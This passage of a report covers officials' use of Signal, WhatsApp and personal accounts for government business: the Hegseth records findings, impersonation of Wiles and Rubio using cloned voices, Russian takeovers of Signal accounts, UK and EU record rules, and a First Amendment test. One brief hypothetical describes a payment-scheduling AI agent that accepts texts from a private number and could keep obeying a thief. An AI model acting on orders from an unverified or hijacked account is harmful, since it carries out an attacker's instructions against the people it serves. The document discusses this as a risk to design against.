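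The department's deputy general counsel sent him an unsigned defence of how Hegseth had handled the records. According to the statement, another member of the chat had set the timer, and Hegseth had been busy with travel and meetings the following week. The statement said that once Hegseth was told to preserve the messages, he saved what he could on March 27, within the law's 20-day limit. It also questioned The Atlantic's transcript, because Hegseth's copy contained at least one message that the magazine's lacked.

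The inspector general replied that the department had given him no documents to support any of this. He found that Hegseth and his office had broken both the records law and the department's own rule. The lawyers had the date right, but the law requires a complete copy, and Hegseth could not make one on the twelfth day because messages had disappeared on the seventh. The doubt about the transcript matters little, since Hegseth confirmed sending the 11:44 message.

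### Other chats, and a cable to the phone

Eight officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that Hegseth had used Signal on his personal phone for other department business, and five described additional group chats. Members used these chats to arrange meetings, deal with press inquiries and tell staff to check their official email.

One of these groups, "Defense Team Huddle", included people from outside the department. An official in the group said Hegseth occasionally used it to assign work to staff, such as creating a Secretary's directive or checking whether a social-media post about diversity programs was correct.

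This was much closer to an order through a personal channel than anything Hegseth posted in the Yemen group. If the account is accurate, staff had good reason to do what he asked. He had the power to ask them for a draft, and he was plainly asking as Secretary. The risk was small because a draft directive binds nobody until the Secretary issues it in the proper form, so an impostor who sent the same request would only have wasted staff time. It would have been different if the message had told staff to treat the text itself as the directive.

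One official said that Hegseth had also posted the Yemen attack details in the Huddle group. The inspector general could not verify this, because he obtained neither the messages nor the phone.

At Hegseth's request, his communications team also set up a way for him to read and control that personal phone from his desk. The department bans phones from the Secretary's Pentagon suite because it is a secure space, so the team left the phone outside and ran a cable from it to a monitor, keyboard and mouse at his desk. The team said that it installed the system on February 27, 2025, and that officials from his office removed it by late April. Hegseth wrote that he had wanted easier access to non-official messages and that the arrangement met the security rules. The inspector general never saw the system working and could not tell whether it met those rules.

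The State Department's technicians had weakened a spam filter so that Clinton's email would get through. At Hegseth's request, government technicians again adapted official equipment to a device that the government did not control and that he was using for official business. His team did at least keep the phone out of the secure space.

### A habit across the department

In its companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed seven of its reports from 2021 to 2024 in which it had found staff using unapproved messaging or other personal technology for work. Those reports contained 48 recommendations, 22 of which were still open in September 2025.

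In several cases people used their own devices because the department had not given them anything suitable. When the pandemic sent staff home in 2020, some parts of the department had not tested whether their systems could cope, and employees resorted to unauthorized video apps and their own laptops, printers and phones. In Romania, Air Force personnel moving military equipment to Ukraine sent official information from personal devices over public networks. The Air Force had not given them the approved equipment they needed or guidance on what was classified. Regional commands that had to work with foreign militaries during the pandemic found that the department's tools did not meet all their needs and were hard for their foreign partners to use.

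Poor equipment is a less convincing explanation for Brett Goldstein, who ran the Defense Digital Service, an office of technology specialists. He regularly used an unauthorized app for official discussions and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates told investigators there was a perception that people used the app to avoid FOIA and the records rules. Poor equipment is an even weaker excuse for Hegseth, who had a communications team with him.

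The department's intelligence and security office thought the problem was compliance. In an earlier survey, 96 percent of the department's components that responded said their people were aware of the risks of outside apps and had been trained on those risks. This is decent evidence that ignorance isn't the main cause, but bad tools could still be a cause, since people who know a rule may break it when they have no other way to get their work done.

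The same office agreed that unofficial messaging was probably widespread but declined to measure how widespread it was. It offered instead to ask supervisors, in a survey planned for 2027, whether they knew of staff doing it, and to warn them not to ask the staff. The inspector general rejected this offer as too late and inadequate.

He also recommended that the department provide its own easy-to-use tools, including group messaging on mobile phones that would work across agencies and with foreign partners. He recommended special training, with a test at the end, for political appointees, generals and senior civilians. The acting chief information officer answered that many such tools existed, but conceded that they did not fully meet the regional commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with allies. The chief information officer's office suggested giving the training one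 on one. This may be sensible, because research on why people leak, funded by the intelligence and security office in 2022, found that some managers believed they "outrank" the need for training.

Software that archives messages automatically would deal with the records problem, but it can create a security problem. A news photograph from a cabinet meeting on April 30, 2025, showed Waltz using a modified version of Signal made by TeleMessage, a company that stores copies of its customers' messages. Within days, a hacker broke into TeleMessage's systems and took some of the stored material, and the company suspended its services.

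### The lawsuit over the messages

On March 25, 2025, the day after The Atlantic's first article, the watchdog group American Oversight sued Hegseth, Rubio, Ratcliffe, Bessent and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, along with the National Archives. The group argued that the chat's messages were federal records and that the officials had unlawfully let them be destroyed. On March 27, Judge James Boasberg ordered the officials to make their best efforts to preserve Signal messages from March 11 to 15, as they had agreed to do at a hearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth* covers the early stages of the case.

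On June 20 Boasberg went further and found that American Oversight was likely to succeed in showing that officials had broken the Federal Records Act. He ordered the agency heads to notify the acting Archivist of any messages from those five days that were probably federal records and at risk of deletion. The acting Archivist then had to ask the Attorney General to step in. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boasberg did not order the government to recover messages that might already be lost, so his order was unlikely to help recover those that had already been automatically deleted.

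Rubio, who had been a member of the chat, was both Secretary of State and acting Archivist. He had to report messages at risk in the first role and would receive the report in the second. The law gives those duties to separate offices so that one can check the other, which is difficult when the same person holds both.

The government asked the court to dismiss the case in July, and in September the two sides paused that request to negotiate. American Oversight's list of filings (2025) shows new declarations from five agencies on April 30, 2026. The parties asked that same day to end the case, and it closed on May 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026). The dismissal was "with prejudice", so American Oversight cannot bring the same claims again. Boasberg's finding in June had been preliminary, so the case ended without a final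 ruling on whether the officials had broken the law.

Senior officials apparently kept using Signal in the same way. Lauren Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, wrote that a separate FOIA lawsuit had revealed 13 more Signal groups of high-ranking officials, and that officials had used the app even after President Trump told his cabinet to stop. One group consisted of Rubio, Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They had named it "SS/APNSA,SD,CJCS", after their abbreviated titles, and set it to delete messages after eight hours.

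## Impersonation of senior officials on phones and messaging apps

Jeffrey Goldberg got into the Yemen chat by mistake, but other people have got into officials' conversations deliberately by impersonating someone the recipient knows. Impersonating an official is easier when that official often does business from a private phone, because recipients are used to informal texts and don't find them suspicious.

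### Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio, 2025

In the spring of 2025, senators, governors and business executives received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles is often in touch with lawmakers who need to reach the President, according to Collins and Treene in *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump’s most powerful advisers*. The messages did not come from her number, SecurityWeek reported, but some people who took the calls heard a voice that sounded like hers.

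The impostor seemed to have the contacts from Wiles's personal phone. President Trump told reporters, "They breached the phone", but ABC News (2025) reported that it was unclear how the impostor got them. The contact list was valuable because it held the private numbers of people who were used to hearing from her.

FBI agents then briefed congressional staff on securing their phones. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Senator Ron Wyden complained to the FBI's director that the bureau was not doing enough to recommend the stronger protections already built into most phones. Those protections might keep a contact list from being stolen, but they can't stop someone who already has the list from calling the people on it.

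In mid-June 2025 someone opened a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used it to pose as the Secretary of State. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the department's cable describing the incident. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a U.S. governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice, and one got a text inviting further contact. The department thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

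The display name looked like a government email address, but it was only a nickname, and the address did not work. A careful recipient who checked for a government address would have seen one, even though the account had no connection to the government. Signal would not have seemed a strange choice either, since newspapers had reported three months earlier that Rubio was in the Signal group about Yemen.

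The press reports on the cable don't explain how the department found out about the impostor. The impostor was writing to outsiders, so the department probably depended on one of them to report it. On July 3 it alerted every U.S. embassy and consulate and suggested that staff warn their outside partners about fake accounts. The cable said there was "no direct cyber threat to the department", but that information shared with outsiders could be exposed if the impostor got into their accounts (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*). The cable was right about the department's own computers, but the department ran neither the app nor the fake account, so it could do little except warn people.

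### What the FBI found

In May 2025 the FBI warned the public about a campaign of fake texts and AI-generated voice messages from "senior US officials". The FBI's December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated such activity back to 2023. The impostors had posed as White House and cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and some had written to officials' relatives and friends.

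The impostors usually began with a text on a subject the recipient knew well, and almost immediately suggested moving to an encrypted app. There they might discuss trade policy or offer a meeting with the President. Some asked for a passport copy, a money transfer, or a code that would let them copy the recipient's contacts. Others asked for an introduction to someone the recipient knew, which helped because that person would then hear about the impostor from a friend.

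Real officials also ask people to move to Signal, so people can't identify an impostor by that request. The FBI did not say how many people had been fooled.

### Attackers inside the real account

People who receive a message from a fake account may be able to compare that account with the real one. In 2026 several governments disclosed a campaign in which attackers took over the real accounts.

On March 9, two Dutch intelligence services announced that Russian state hackers were trying to get into the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of dignitaries, military personnel and civil servants around the world. The victims included Dutch government employees, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026). The attackers usually posed as the app's support staff and persuaded people to give up their security codes. In other cases they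 linked their own device to the victim's account, so that they and the victim could both use it.

The official figure for the whole campaign is "thousands" of accounts worldwide, according to *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a warning issued later that month by the FBI and CISA, the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency. In June the two agencies attributed the campaign partly to officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. Moscow has repeatedly denied accusations of cyberattacks.

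Germany has published no count of victims. *Bundestag und Bundesregierung erst im Februar vor Attacke gewarnt*, an article on netzpolitik.org, says that two federal ministers, Karin Prien and Verena Hubertz, and the president of the Bundestag, Julia Klöckner, reportedly fell for the trick, but that the authorities refused to discuss individual cases. The campaign had been running since at least September 2025, but Germany's domestic intelligence service did not warn the Bundestag and the cabinet until February 6, 2026.

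Der Spiegel put the number of accounts in German politics at 300 or more, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Germany believes Russia responsible for global cyber campaign on Signal, WhatsApp*. Researchers at Amnesty International found more than 13,700 phone numbers in the attackers' database in January (Reuter 2026, *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*). The numbers belonged to potential victims, and nobody has published how many of them gave up their codes.

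The number of compromised accounts understates the damage, because each one gives attackers access to every group its owner belongs to. Klöckner was reportedly in a Signal group with the leaders of her party, including Chancellor Friedrich Merz. *Attacke auf Politik und Journalismus* reports that the intelligence service told members of the Bundestag to assume that attackers were reading many parliamentary group chats almost unnoticed, and that it suspected many more cases than it knew of.

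The attackers also used stolen accounts to reach new victims. *Phishing via Messenger-Dienste insbesondere Signal* (2026), a German guide for victims, describes a message that invites the recipient to a new chat group and comes from the real account of someone they know.

In June, the FBI seized 26 web addresses connected with the campaign, but the attacks continued. In November, *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) reported a new wave of phishing attacks on journalists and politicians in France and Germany. One French lawyer received a message that seemed to come from a good friend with whom he often talked politics. It was unclear whether these attempts had worked.

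The official warnings describe attackers who read messages, collect contacts and trick more people. They don't mention anyone using a stolen account to give a department a false order, perhaps because spies would rather listen than draw attention to themselves. Nothing in the app would have prevented such an order, since whoever controls an account can send messages from it.

### Why encryption doesn't help

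Signal encrypts each message on the sender's device, and only the recipient's devices can decrypt it, so the phone company, Signal itself and anyone who intercepts the message can't read it. The voicemails from the Rubio impersonator had the same protection. Encryption secures messages between two accounts but doesn't verify who is using either account.

Signal could truthfully announce that nobody had broken its encryption while government officials were losing their accounts. The Dutch services thought Russia was interested in Signal because of its good reputation, which attracts governments that want to protect their conversations.

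The app offers one piece of evidence about identity, a "safety number" derived from each pair of users' encryption keys, and it displays a notice when that number changes. The German guide lists the notice as one sign that someone has taken over a contact's account. But the notice can also appear when a colleague gets a new phone, so people learn to ignore it. If the attacker has only linked an extra device, the owner keeps the account and may notice nothing.

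### What recipients had to go on

A display name is almost no evidence of who sent a message. A phone number is better evidence, but people change numbers, and some of those contacted by the Wiles impersonator may have assumed she had a new one. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, promised extra warnings when a stranger's number first makes contact. These should help against newly created accounts, like the one impersonating Rubio, but not after an impostor takes over a real account, because the message then arrives from an existing contact in an old conversation.

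People used to trust a voice more than a text. The FBI's warning advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice to tell a real caller from a cloned voice, "as they can sound nearly identical." That similarity is a good reason not to rely on listening, and a voicemail is even harder to judge because the recipient can't ask the caller a question. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* recounts how a Ferrari executive stopped a similar attack in 2024 by asking the caller a question.

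The way someone writes is harder for an outsider to fake, but an intruder may have plenty of messages to copy. The FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warned that attackers had begun asking for the key to a victim's backup, which can give them old messages as well as new ones. Somebody who has read a year of the cabinet secretary's texts to her grants chief knows how she writes, what they joke about, and about the sailboat, so a question whose answer is in those texts would not verify that she sent the message.

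Both agencies recommend setting messages to delete automatically so that an intruder has less to read. They add that people with employer-issued devices should check that the records rules allow this. A message deleted from a private phone may have been the only copy.

The most useful advice in all these warnings is to confirm a message through a second channel. The FBI tells people to find the official's number independently and call it. It also suggests checking a friend's new number or app through a "previously confirmed platform". This works against a fake account but could fail after a takeover, because the attacker may control the account on that platform. For that reason, the Dutch services and the later American warning tell people to check outside the messaging app.

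### Official accounts get breached too

Attackers also break into official accounts, and the FBI's May warning covered both personal and official accounts. In October 2026, somebody took over the mailbox of a local manager of Merz's party and sent fraudulent messages to 6,500 contacts, including Merz, according to ntv's *Hacker kapern CDU-Konto und schicken Phishing-Mail an Merz* (2026). The mailbox belonged to a party, but attackers could take over a ministry's mailbox in the same way.

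At the start of November, Germany's digital minister confirmed an attack on the iPhones of members of the government and the Bundestag. ZDFheute's *Hackerangriff mit Spyware* reported that the suspected spyware can probably infect a phone without any mistake by its owner, and can then read encrypted chats. It was unclear whether the attack had succeeded. An official app would offer little protection on an infected phone.

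The advantage of an official account is that the institution can respond to a break-in. If a thief got into the cabinet secretary's department email, technicians could lock the account, check when the intruder had logged in, find the messages sent from it and tell each recipient which were false. They could give her a new login at the same address. They could also have required a stronger login from the start.

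The department can do almost none of this for her private Signal account. The German guide warns that a victim who has completely lost an account cannot recover it, and that the Signal Foundation cannot delete it. Victims have to call or email their contacts and ask them to block the old account. The department may not even learn of a takeover. taz's *Signal-Angriffe im Regierungsviertel* pointed out that members of the Bundestag could keep one to themselves, although they were supposed to tell all their contacts.

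After the attacks, Klöckner urged members to use Wire, a messaging app that the Bundestag's administration provides. When one of her deputies called for a ban on Signal, taz compared it to abolishing telephones because swindlers use them to call grandparents. An administration that runs the accounts can close a stolen one, so the switch could still be worthwhile even though people can give away their codes on any app. The Bundestag has limited power to require the switch, because German law makes its members independent and it can't manage their phones the way a company manages its employees' phones.

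The same difference would matter to the AI agent that schedules the harbor-grant payments. If it took instructions only from the secretary's department account, locking that account would also stop the thief from instructing the agent. If it accepted texts from her private number, it could keep obeying the thief until she noticed, told the department, and someone removed her number from its list.

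## Ministers' WhatsApp messages in Britain and a Commission president's texts

The British government lets ministers and officials use WhatsApp, Signal and private email for official business, as long as they copy anything significant to a government system. The current version of that rule dates from March 2023. Ministers had already been working this way for years, and much of what the public knows about the practice comes from lawsuits and inquiries over the Covid-19 pandemic.

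### The High Court ruling of 2022

Two campaign groups, All the Citizens and the Good Law Project, asked the High Court to declare the practice unlawful, arguing that it destroyed public records. The government did not dispute that some ministers, civil servants and unpaid advisers had used private email, sent WhatsApp messages from their own phones, and set messages to delete themselves.

The judgment in *The Queen (on the application of All the Citizens)* (Singh and Johnson, 2022) includes among its examples Boris Johnson, who edited his speeches on a private email account while prime minister because it was easier. He then sent the edits to a government address in his private office, the team of civil servants who manage a minister's work, and they made the changes. This arrangement was sensible because his staff acted only on what reached them at an official address.

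The other example is messier. On March 24, 2020, the day after Johnson announced the first lockdown, his chief adviser wrote to a WhatsApp group that included Johnson and the health secretary. The adviser told the health secretary that the Treasury was still waiting for his department's submission on antibody tests, and asked him to get this clarified "super-urgent". An adviser can't order a cabinet minister to do something on his own authority. But Johnson was in the group, so the health secretary had some reason to treat the request as coming from the prime minister. The judges could read the exchange because the adviser had since published it on his blog.

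The government disclosed more than 30 policies and guidance documents on the subject, some of which conflicted. One allowed officials to use channels other than government email. An unpublished note barred ministers from using personal devices or apps for any government business, and the Ministerial Code required them to follow it.

The judges nonetheless found that nobody had broken the law. The Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to make arrangements for selecting records that deserve permanent preservation and keeping them safe. The judges held that this duty doesn't require departments to keep every record until the selection is made, or restrict which phone a minister may use. A department that burned all its papers would break the law, but losing one message doesn't prove that a department had no arrangements. The Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to information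 that a public body holds, but doesn't oblige the body to keep any. Deleting a record to defeat a request already made can, however, be a crime.

The campaigners also argued that the government must follow its own policies unless it has a good reason not to. The judges said courts had developed this principle largely in cases about people in detention, and found no breach. Local Government Lawyer's *Judges dismiss legal challenge over use of WhatsApp* reported that they gave permission to appeal because the issues were important. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal that December.

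The judges compared a WhatsApp exchange to a conversation in a corridor, which a minister has no duty to write down. The comparison is partly fair, since people do use WhatsApp for remarks they would once have made in corridors, but a message remains until somebody deletes it or sets the app to delete it. British courts still see little wrong with deletion. In July 2026 the High Court upheld guidance requiring London police officers to set WhatsApp on their work phones to delete conversations after 90 days, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Met Police 90-day WhatsApp auto-deletion policy despite ICO concerns*.

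### The health department and the Covid-19 Inquiry

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, spent a year investigating the use of private channels at the Department of Health and Social Care. It published its report, *Behind the screens*, in July 2022. According to Computer Weekly, the department had disclosed that its ministers and officials did government business through 55 private accounts: 29 on WhatsApp, 17 for text messages, eight for email and one on LinkedIn. Some of the exchanges were with companies offering protective equipment and Covid tests.

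The ICO found clear evidence that ministers regularly copied information to government accounts, but also a risk that some did not always do so. This is the best evidence that a copying rule can work, but it is limited because a message that stayed on a private phone may leave no trace in the department for investigators to find.

The ICO reprimanded the department over data protection but did not conclude that public bodies should never send personal data to private channels (ICO, *Department of Health and Social Care*, 2022). It asked the government for a wider review, which began only four years later.

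In May 2023 the Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence, issued a notice for Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages, diaries and notebooks from January 2020 to February 2022. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, said that it did not have the messages and that much of the material was irrelevant. It went to court to avoid handing over everything, spent nearly £200,000 and lost, according to Left Foot Forward's *Boris Johnson’s WhatsApp messages mysteriously disappeared from Penny Mordaunt’s phone* (2023). The court held that the inquiry's chair could see the material and judge its relevance for herself, so she, rather than the Cabinet Office, would separate the official messages from the rest.

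But she could not see messages that had been lost. Johnson told the inquiry that the disappearance of about 5,000 messages from his phone might have had "something to do with the app going down and then coming up again". Penny Mordaunt, a minister during the pandemic, had lost her own exchanges with him. In one from February 2020 she had raised shielding in care homes, and she recalled Johnson agreeing to take it to a meeting. If her memory is right, the prime minister made a policy commitment in a chat that neither of them could later produce.

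Mordaunt tried fourteen times to arrange a meeting about this with Johnson's chief of staff. She was then quoted £1,000 a day for six weeks to have her phone examined in an attempt to recover the record, though a government-approved contractor offered to do it for £1,000 in total. By contrast, a senior civil servant who worked with Johnson had turned on disappearing messages a month before the government announced the inquiry, according to The Independent's *Government unsure if deleted Mandelson messages can be recovered*.

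### What the 2023 guidance allows

The UK government published *Using non-corporate communication channels (e.g. WhatsApp, private email, SMS) for government business* on March 30, 2023, setting new rules for ministers, their political advisers, civil servants and contractors. A channel is "non-corporate" if the department has no access to the information in it. By that definition WhatsApp is non-corporate even on a government phone, but what people may send through it depends on who manages the phone.

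| Information | Phone or computer that the department manages | Phone or computer that only its owner manages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret or Top Secret | Never | Never |
| Significant, or marked as needing extra protection | With particular care and attention to record-keeping | Only in exceptional circumstances, and the user should report it |
| Logistical or otherwise minor | Allowed | Allowed, with attention to security |

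Information is significant if it materially affects the direction of a piece of work or is evidence of a material change in a situation. Whoever holds it should save it to a government system by forwarding the message, taking a screenshot or noting its substance. Each person decides which messages qualify and how often to copy them, and should check one last time before changing phones or leaving the post. American officials, by contrast, have 20 days to copy theirs. Users may turn on disappearing messages as long as this doesn't interfere with record-keeping or transparency.

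Under the guidance, government communications belong to the Crown, so a minister who has them on her own phone holds them on her department's behalf. The guidance is less helpful for deciding in what capacity a minister is writing. It excludes personal, political and constituency conversations, but if one of them "drifts" into government business, the duties apply. According to the earlier guidance on private email, this is hard to judge. Ministers act as members of the government, as constituency MPs and as members of a party, and no single factor determines which role applies. A health minister who texts an official about the hospital in her own constituency could be acting in any of the three roles.

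The guidance is about record-keeping, and it suggests that ministers add private office staff to their WhatsApp groups to copy messages into the record. It doesn't help a civil servant decide whether to act on an instruction that arrives by WhatsApp. Later guidance told private offices to put decisions made on WhatsApp into the official record, though not the whole conversation, according to Civil Service World's *Decisions made via WhatsApp must go on official record, Cabinet Office says*.

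### Disappearing messages and the Mandelson files

The government promised to review the guidance by the end of 2025 but missed the deadline. It also appears never to have checked whether ministers follow the guidance. When an MP asked for an assessment of their compliance, Thomas-Symonds (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Ministers and Special Advisers* that a review was planned.

In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sacked Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In February 2026 the House of Commons passed a "humble address", a motion that ordered the government to publish its papers and messages about Mandelson's appointment. The files released in June contained only a few texts between the two men. Starmer had been using disappearing messages on WhatsApp, so any messages they exchanged there may be lost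 (Hughes, in *Starmer uses disappearing messages in WhatsApp, No 10 reveals*).

Starmer's spokesman replied that the guidance permits the setting and that Starmer had complied with the motion "by providing the information he holds". Both claims may be true, but only the two men in the conversation had read the deleted messages, so nobody can check whether the messages were significant.

Darren Jones, the minister who answered to the Commons for the disclosures, had the same difficulty with his own phone. He had exchanged WhatsApp messages with Mandelson but told MPs that "there are no messages to consider", according to the debate transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026). In another debate, Jones said he shared the Intelligence and Security Committee's concern about the extensive use of these channels (Parallel Parliament).

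More messages emerged in November 2026. On the day of Starmer's cabinet reshuffle in September 2025, Mandelson had texted the prime minister's chief of staff, Morgan McSweeney, to ask whether he was moving Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. He then told McSweeney to "solve" his Darren Jones issue by giving Jones the technology department. Self (2026), in *Mandelson lobbied Morgan McSweeney on cabinet reshuffle*, reported that Jones got a different job. Mandelson's text was worded like an instruction, but McSweeney knew without checking that an ambassador has no authority over who sits in the cabinet.

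In July 2026 the government appointed Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, to lead the overdue review. He is due to report in early 2027 (Dunton, 2026, *Ministers launch review of 'non-corporate comms channels' in government*). A government minister had told the House of Lords that the guidance was clear (Westminster Brief's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address*), but the UK government's *Terms of Reference for an Independent Review* acknowledges a "current lack of clarity". The 2023 rules appear to remain in force until Finkelstein reports and the government responds.

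### Ursula von der Leyen's texts with Pfizer

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to address what an institution must tell people who ask for texts it claims not to have, an issue the British judges had not faced. In April 2021 The New York Times reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had exchanged texts and calls with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, while the EU was negotiating a very large purchase of Covid vaccines. In May 2022 Matina Stevi, a journalist at the paper, requested all their text messages since the start of 2021 under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission replied that it did not hold any.

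Stevi and the paper sued, and on May 14, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's reply (case T-36/23). EU courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it denies having a document, but an applicant can rebut this with relevant and consistent evidence. The paper did so with its interviews of von der Leyen and Bourla, who had both talked about the messages. The Commission then had to explain credibly why it couldn't find them.

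The judges found that the Commission's answers rested on assumptions or on changing and imprecise information. It had not described in any detail where it had searched, or made clear whether the texts had been deleted, either deliberately or automatically, or whether von der Leyen had changed her phone. It also claimed that it needed to register only documents with important or lasting content, but it gave no plausible reason why texts about the vaccine purchase did not qualify.

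The court did not order the Commission to produce the texts, and it did not condemn von der Leyen for dealing with Bourla by text. According to press reports, the Commission gave a fuller answer that summer, saying that her chief of staff had looked at the messages in 2021 and decided that they only arranged calls, so nobody registered them. It also said that von der Leyen had since replaced the phone. The newspaper had won its case, but it received an explanation instead of the messages. The ruling is still useful because an institution that has to account for its president's texts has a reason to find out what happens to them.

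### Chatbots

Consumer chatbots are the newest unofficial channel, and an officeholder who uses one is writing to a machine that a private company runs. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, the minister whose job Mandelson later asked about. Kyle's department refused the first request because it also covered his personal use, then released what he had typed in his official capacity. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. None of this was sensitive, but officials still had to decide which prompts he had written in his official capacity, as they would have done with his texts.

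More worryingly, Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automatic security warnings. Most staff in his department could not open ChatGPT at work, but Gottumukkala had a special exception. CISA described his use as short-term and limited. When ministers use WhatsApp, the government may be left without a copy of its own information, whereas Gottumukkala's department still had its files but an outside company now had them too.

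### Permission or prohibition

The Scottish Government, whose ministers faced their own accusations of deleting messages during the pandemic, has removed WhatsApp and similar apps from official devices, including ministers' (Scottish Government, *Mobile messaging apps removed from government devices*). Its *Mobile messaging apps* policy bars staff from using such apps at all for everyday government work. In 2024 a committee of MPs urged ministers in London to ban WhatsApp on official devices too, unless they could make its use transparent.

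A ban doesn't depend on a busy minister remembering to take screenshots, but ministers can get around it by using their own phones. The Pentagon's ban did not stop Pete Hegseth from using Signal. When the prime minister's office let its staff install WhatsApp on their work phones in March 2021, one of its reasons was to stop them from using personal ones. Removing the app could push conversations back to devices that the department can't search.

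People are more likely to follow a ban if they have an equally convenient alternative. France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Belgium have begun moving officials to messaging apps under government control, and the Commission planned to finish its own move by the end of 2026, according to Minfin's *Європа відмовляється від WhatsApp і Signal* (2026), a summary of a Politico report. A government that runs the app can set it to keep a copy of every message automatically, or to delete messages, as the Cabinet Office did with an approved chat app that erased them after 24 hours.

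Durrant argues in *Using WhatsApp in government should come with clear responsibilities* that WhatsApp is now embedded in how the British government works and that ministers need to do more to use it well. The permissive rule suits the way ministers work, and those in the health department followed something like it much of the time. But it lets ministers decide which messages to keep, even when a missing message may protect them. The government could reduce that problem by requiring ministers to include a civil servant in every work group and to turn off disappearing messages there. Those requirements would not have preserved Starmer's one-to-one chats with Mandelson, because the two had known each other for years and were unlikely to invite a civil servant to join.

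## Officials' personal social-media accounts, as speech and as orders

A WhatsApp message is addressed to someone, but when an officeholder posts on a personal social-media account, the staff who might have to act on the post see it when the public does. They may not know whether the officeholder is talking to them.

Courts have considered whether an official who posts on a personal account is speaking for the office or as a private person, which matters most to citizens who want to reply. They have also considered whether such a post is an order that other officials must carry out. A post can be official without being an order. For example, a mayor who uses her own Facebook page to remind residents that property taxes are due on Friday may be speaking for the city, but she isn't ordering her staff to do anything.

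### The President's Twitter account

Donald Trump opened the Twitter account @realDonaldTrump in 2009, when he was a businessman and television host. He kept using it after he became President in January 2017, although the presidency had its own account, @POTUS. He also blocked some people who criticized him, which stopped them from seeing or replying to his posts while logged in. That July, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, and seven people he had blocked sued him.

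The First Amendment restricts what the government may do to speakers, but private people can ignore anyone they like. The government's lawyers conceded that Trump had blocked the seven users for criticizing him, so much of *Knight First Amendment Institute v. Trump* depended on whether he had done so as an official or as a private person. They argued that he had opened the account as a private citizen, still controlled it himself, and had blocked people as any other user could.

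The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled against Trump in July 2019. The judges looked at how he had used his Twitter account since taking office. He described himself on it as the 45th President, White House staff helped him run it, and he used it to announce changes in policy and in his senior staff. His press secretary had called the tweets official statements, and the National Archives had advised the White House that they were presidential records. The judges held that because he used the account for the work of his office, he was also acting as an official when he blocked people from it.

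In April 2021 the Supreme Court vacated the ruling that the First Amendment limited what Trump could do with his account. The dispute was moot because Twitter had banned the account in January, while he was still President, and he had left office later that month. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with vacating the ruling but added that it was odd to treat a space as the government's when a private company could close it at will.

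### The Supreme Court's test in *Lindke v. Freed*

The Supreme Court took up the subject again in a case about a much less famous account. James Freed converted his private Facebook profile into a public page because it had reached the limit of 5,000 friends, according to *Lindke v. Freed*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. In 2014 he became city manager of Port Huron, Michigan. He posted mostly about his family but sometimes about his job. During the pandemic a resident, Kevin Lindke, left comments criticizing the city's response. Freed deleted the comments and later blocked him, and Lindke sued.

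Judges had disagreed about how to decide such cases. The trial court had found that Freed ran his page in a private capacity, partly because most of the posts were personal, and the appeals court had agreed, according to the UNC School of Government's *When Can a Public Official Face Liability for Blocking Users or Deleting* (2024). In a California case about two school-board members, another appeals court had asked whether their pages had the "appearance and content" of official ones, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court and Social Media*.

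In March 2024 Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a unanimous Court, set a two-part test. An official's social-media activity counts as the government's act only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government on that matter and purported to use that authority in the post. Freed's job alone did not settle the question. The Congressional Research Service's *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials' Use of Social Media* points out that public employees keep some right to speak as private people, even about things they know from work. The authority must also come from law or settled custom. An official can't create it by making a page look impressive, because it "must be real, not a mirage", according to the opinion as quoted in an article on JD Supra.

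Barrett illustrated both parts of the test. A city manager who posts a list of restaurants that failed their health inspections speaks only for himself if public health isn't part of his job. A school-board president acts for the board when he announces at a board meeting that the board has lifted its pandemic restrictions, but he speaks as a private citizen when he tells friends the same news at a barbecue.

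The cabinet secretary with the sailboat could easily write both kinds of post on one account. On Saturday she posts a photograph of the harbor, captioned "Pile drivers at six in the morning again. Somebody should stop paying these people." On Monday she posts, "As Secretary, I am extending the deadline for harbor-grant applications to June 30." *Lindke* interpreted a statute about state and local officials, but its reasoning works well enough for sorting her posts.

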